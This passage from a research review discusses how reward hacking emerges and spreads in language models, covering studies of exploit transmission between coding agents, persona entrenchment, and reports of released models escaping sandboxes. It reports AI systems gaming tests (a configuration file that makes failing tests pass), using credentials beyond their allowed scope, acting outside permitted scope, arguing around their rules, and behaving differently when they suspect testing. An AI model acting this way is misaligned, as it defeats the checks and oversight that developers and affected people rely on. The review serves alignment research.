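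Differences between models probably explain more of the disagreement than either idea. Both studies trained GPT-OSS 120B by reinforcement learning, and it showed little additional misconduct in either. In one version of the UK experiments, it became less misaligned. Supervised fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-OSS and Kimi broadly misaligned, so reinforcement learning on exploits may just be less effective at causing broad misalignment. Khursheed and colleagues likewise found almost no extreme misalignment in gpt-oss-20b after it learned to hack, although it took harmful actions slightly more often in simulated workplace scenarios.

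The studies also measure misconduct differently. Golechha and colleagues replaced Anthropic's graders with a stricter one because the originals had counted confused or evasive answers from small models as misaligned. Jose and Stastny average ten scores, including ratings of whether the model did anything disappointing or worth a person's attention, so their 0.25 is not comparable to a 25% rate of serious misconduct. Some trained models cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so tests that rely on that reasoning can miss some of the cheating.

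### Exploits that pass from one agent to another

An exploit can also spread without further training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models on documents about a testing environment and then by reinforcement learning, until the models cheated on programming problems. One, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, usually cheated by adding a configuration file that made failing tests count as passes. The researchers showed programs by these models to other agents as examples of a teammate's work on different problems.

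The table shows how often other models then cheated. The last column includes only problems where the first attempt failed and the model could revise its program after seeing the error.

| Model that saw the programs | 3 examples | 10 examples | 10 examples, revising after failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 24.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 44.4% |
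| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 80.6% |

GPT-5.5 almost never copied the exploit on its first attempt, but it did so in about a quarter of the cases where it failed and had to retry, so failure acted as a second cue. The low figure for Opus 4.7 in the last column is a little misleading because the model had already passed most problems by cheating on its first attempt.

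The exploit also spread when the same small model wrote plans in ordinary language instead of programs. Llama 3.3 70B, working from these plans, cheated on 16% of problems with one attempt and on 41% when both models could revise their work. It never cheated with an untrained planner. In the programming test, source models that had only read the documents, or had only gone through reinforcement learning, passed on almost none of the cheating. This is probably because the first group knew the exploit but seldom used it, while the second seldom found it.

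Hu and colleagues also worked out when an exploit should spread along a chain of agents that learn from one another's programs. Suppose a small share x of the accepted programs contains the exploit, and each new agent sees k of them. The chance that it sees one with the exploit is about kx. If it then copies the exploit with probability θ, and otherwise solves the problem honestly with probability u, the share in the next generation is about

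x × kθ / u

The exploit spreads if kθ/u is greater than 1, where k is the number of examples, θ is the chance of copying the exploit from each one, and u is the share of problems agents solve honestly. With five examples and a 4% chance of copying, the ratio is 0.5 when agents solve 40% of problems honestly and 2 when they solve only 10%. The exploit should therefore spread most easily on hard problems, where there are fewer honest solutions to dilute it. In experiments on hard problems, it persisted in several chains after the original cheating model had left. In some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, it became more common as the agents added increasingly persuasive comments to justify it.

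Copying the exploit did not change the models' weights. The copying resembles Baldwin's social heredity, and starting an agent in a fresh context with no shared files would be like raising a young animal alone. But if a developer later trained a model on these agents' successful transcripts, the exploit could enter the weights of a model that would never have found it on its own. Asking agents to review their own work, or using a separate agent to check it, reduced the number of hacks, although the checkers also rejected some honest solutions.

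### Reversing a behavior with contrary examples

Once a behavior appears almost every time, its rate is a poor measure of how firmly training has fixed it. A better test is to add context that discourages the behavior and measure how often it still appears. A behavior that withstands such context is a little like a canalized trait in biology, which develops in much the same way despite differences in environment.

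Berczi, Kim and colleagues, in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, tried this with a persona. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless facts about Adolf Hitler, written as first-person answers. The model began to identify as Hitler, and its answers to unrelated questions became less aligned. The researchers then filled the prompt with contrary examples, in which an assistant answered similar questions as an ordinary AI.

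After two passes through the training data, the model identified as Hitler 71% of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 68% of the alignment score it had lost. After five passes, it identified as Hitler 99% of the time, and the contrary examples recovered 14% of the lost score. These recovery figures describe an average score, not the share of answers that returned to normal. For example, if training had lowered the score from 90 to 50, a 68% recovery would bring it back to about 77, and a 14% recovery to about 56.

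The growing resistance does not require any new mechanism. Berczi and colleagues suggest that training and context both shift the log-odds of a persona. If the contrary examples always lowered them by 3, a persona that appears 71% of the time would fall to 11%, but one that appears 99% of the time would fall only to 83%. In the two-number example, testing with contrary examples would show how far training has raised b, even after the rate has stopped rising visibly.

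Contrary examples may also need to contain the behavior's cue. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to adopt the persona only when the question had special formatting tags. Contrary examples with the tags cut the persona's rate from 60% to 0%. With contrary examples that lacked the tags, the rate rose to 72%, though with about 100 answers per test, that rise could be chance. A developer's honest examples could likewise fail to correct a cue-dependent exploit if they lack the cue.

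The experiment shows that a few more passes of supervised training can make a persona much harder to reverse, but not that reinforcement learning entrenches exploits at the same rate. Supervised training pushes the model toward the same 90 answers on every pass, whereas GRPO stops changing the weights once every attempt at a task succeeds. In Jose and Stastny's runs, misalignment stopped rising once the hacking rate reached its ceiling, so further reinforcement learning may add little.

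There is less direct evidence from reinforcement learning. The prompt that called reward hacking evil at first lowered the hacking rate, which suggests that instructions could still suppress the behavior. The rate soon climbed back, but training was still rewarding the exploit, so the models had an incentive to ignore the prompt. Adding the prompt after training had stopped would be a cleaner test of whether instructions can suppress the behavior.

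Khursheed and colleagues came closer to this in their experiment on harmful requests. After training, they reminded the models of their constitution, either in the instructions or at the start of the reasoning. Neither reminder brought the rate of harmful answers back near its original level. One reason may be that the models had learned to argue that the rules did not apply, as they did in the reasoning for 92% of their harmful answers. For example, they described a homemade blade as only a small weapon. The experiment is only loosely comparable to the persona experiment, because it used reminders of rules rather than a series of contrary examples.

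A behavior that disappears during training can return. In several long runs by Golechha and colleagues, models that had learned to hack lost nearly all their reward, then learned to hack again more robustly. The researchers have no explanation and say it may be a quirk of the training method. Still, a developer who tested only while reward was low would have concluded that the exploit was gone.

### What reports on released models show

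Developers have published much more about misbehavior in released models in 2026, partly because of serious incidents during testing. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic then searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems. The evaluation had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe.

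In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and a simulated network to break into. Anthropic had switched off the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards for the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organizations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

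Both problems resemble what reinforcement learning produced in some of the experiments above. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that training against a model's rules may have contributed to incidents like these. But the resemblance does not show that it did, since a model could also learn from human writing how to argue its way around rules.

Later models appear to reach outside their sandbox (an isolated environment) less often. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5. A drop this large is very unlikely to be chance unless there were very few scenarios.

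The decline in the use of stray credentials from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 reveals almost nothing about where the behavior came from or what reduced it. Mythos 5 may have learned the behavior in training environments that rewarded it, or it may have started with a general tendency to use whatever it found. In September, Anthropic said it was fixing or removing environments that encourage misaligned behavior and expanding its alignment training, and warned that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. Either measure could have lowered the rate in Mythos 5.2. To separate their effects, a developer would have to compare versions of the same model that differ in only one part of their training.

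Some of the apparent improvement could come from the model recognizing that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Anthropic's graders judged Mythos 5.2 to have let a suspicion of being tested affect a choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that the company says little about how this changed the model's behavior. Suppose the suspicion always prevented misuse of credentials. If it arose in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, the misuse rate in the rest would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it arose in 90% of them, the rate in the rest would be 31%, and most of the apparent improvement could come from recognizing the test.

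This concern has empirical support. peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated much less when told it was in a benchmark. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. But peralice's experiment used a different task, so its figures cannot be used to correct the sandbox result.

Comparing figures from different tests can also suggest false trends. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of the system card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, gives a hacking rate of 3.8% on computer-use tasks when the prompt forbade hacking, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6. The 39% figure for Mythos 5 is about ten times higher than that 3.8%, but it comes from a test of something else, the use of outside files and credentials in a weakened sandbox, so the difference does not show that the later model is worse.

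Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers it "somewhat unlikely" that training gave the models it covers unknown misalignment that appears across many situations. It separately assesses misalignment that appears only in certain contexts and rates the expected harm from it as low, but acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. An exploit that depends on a cue would be an example of this context-dependent misalignment.
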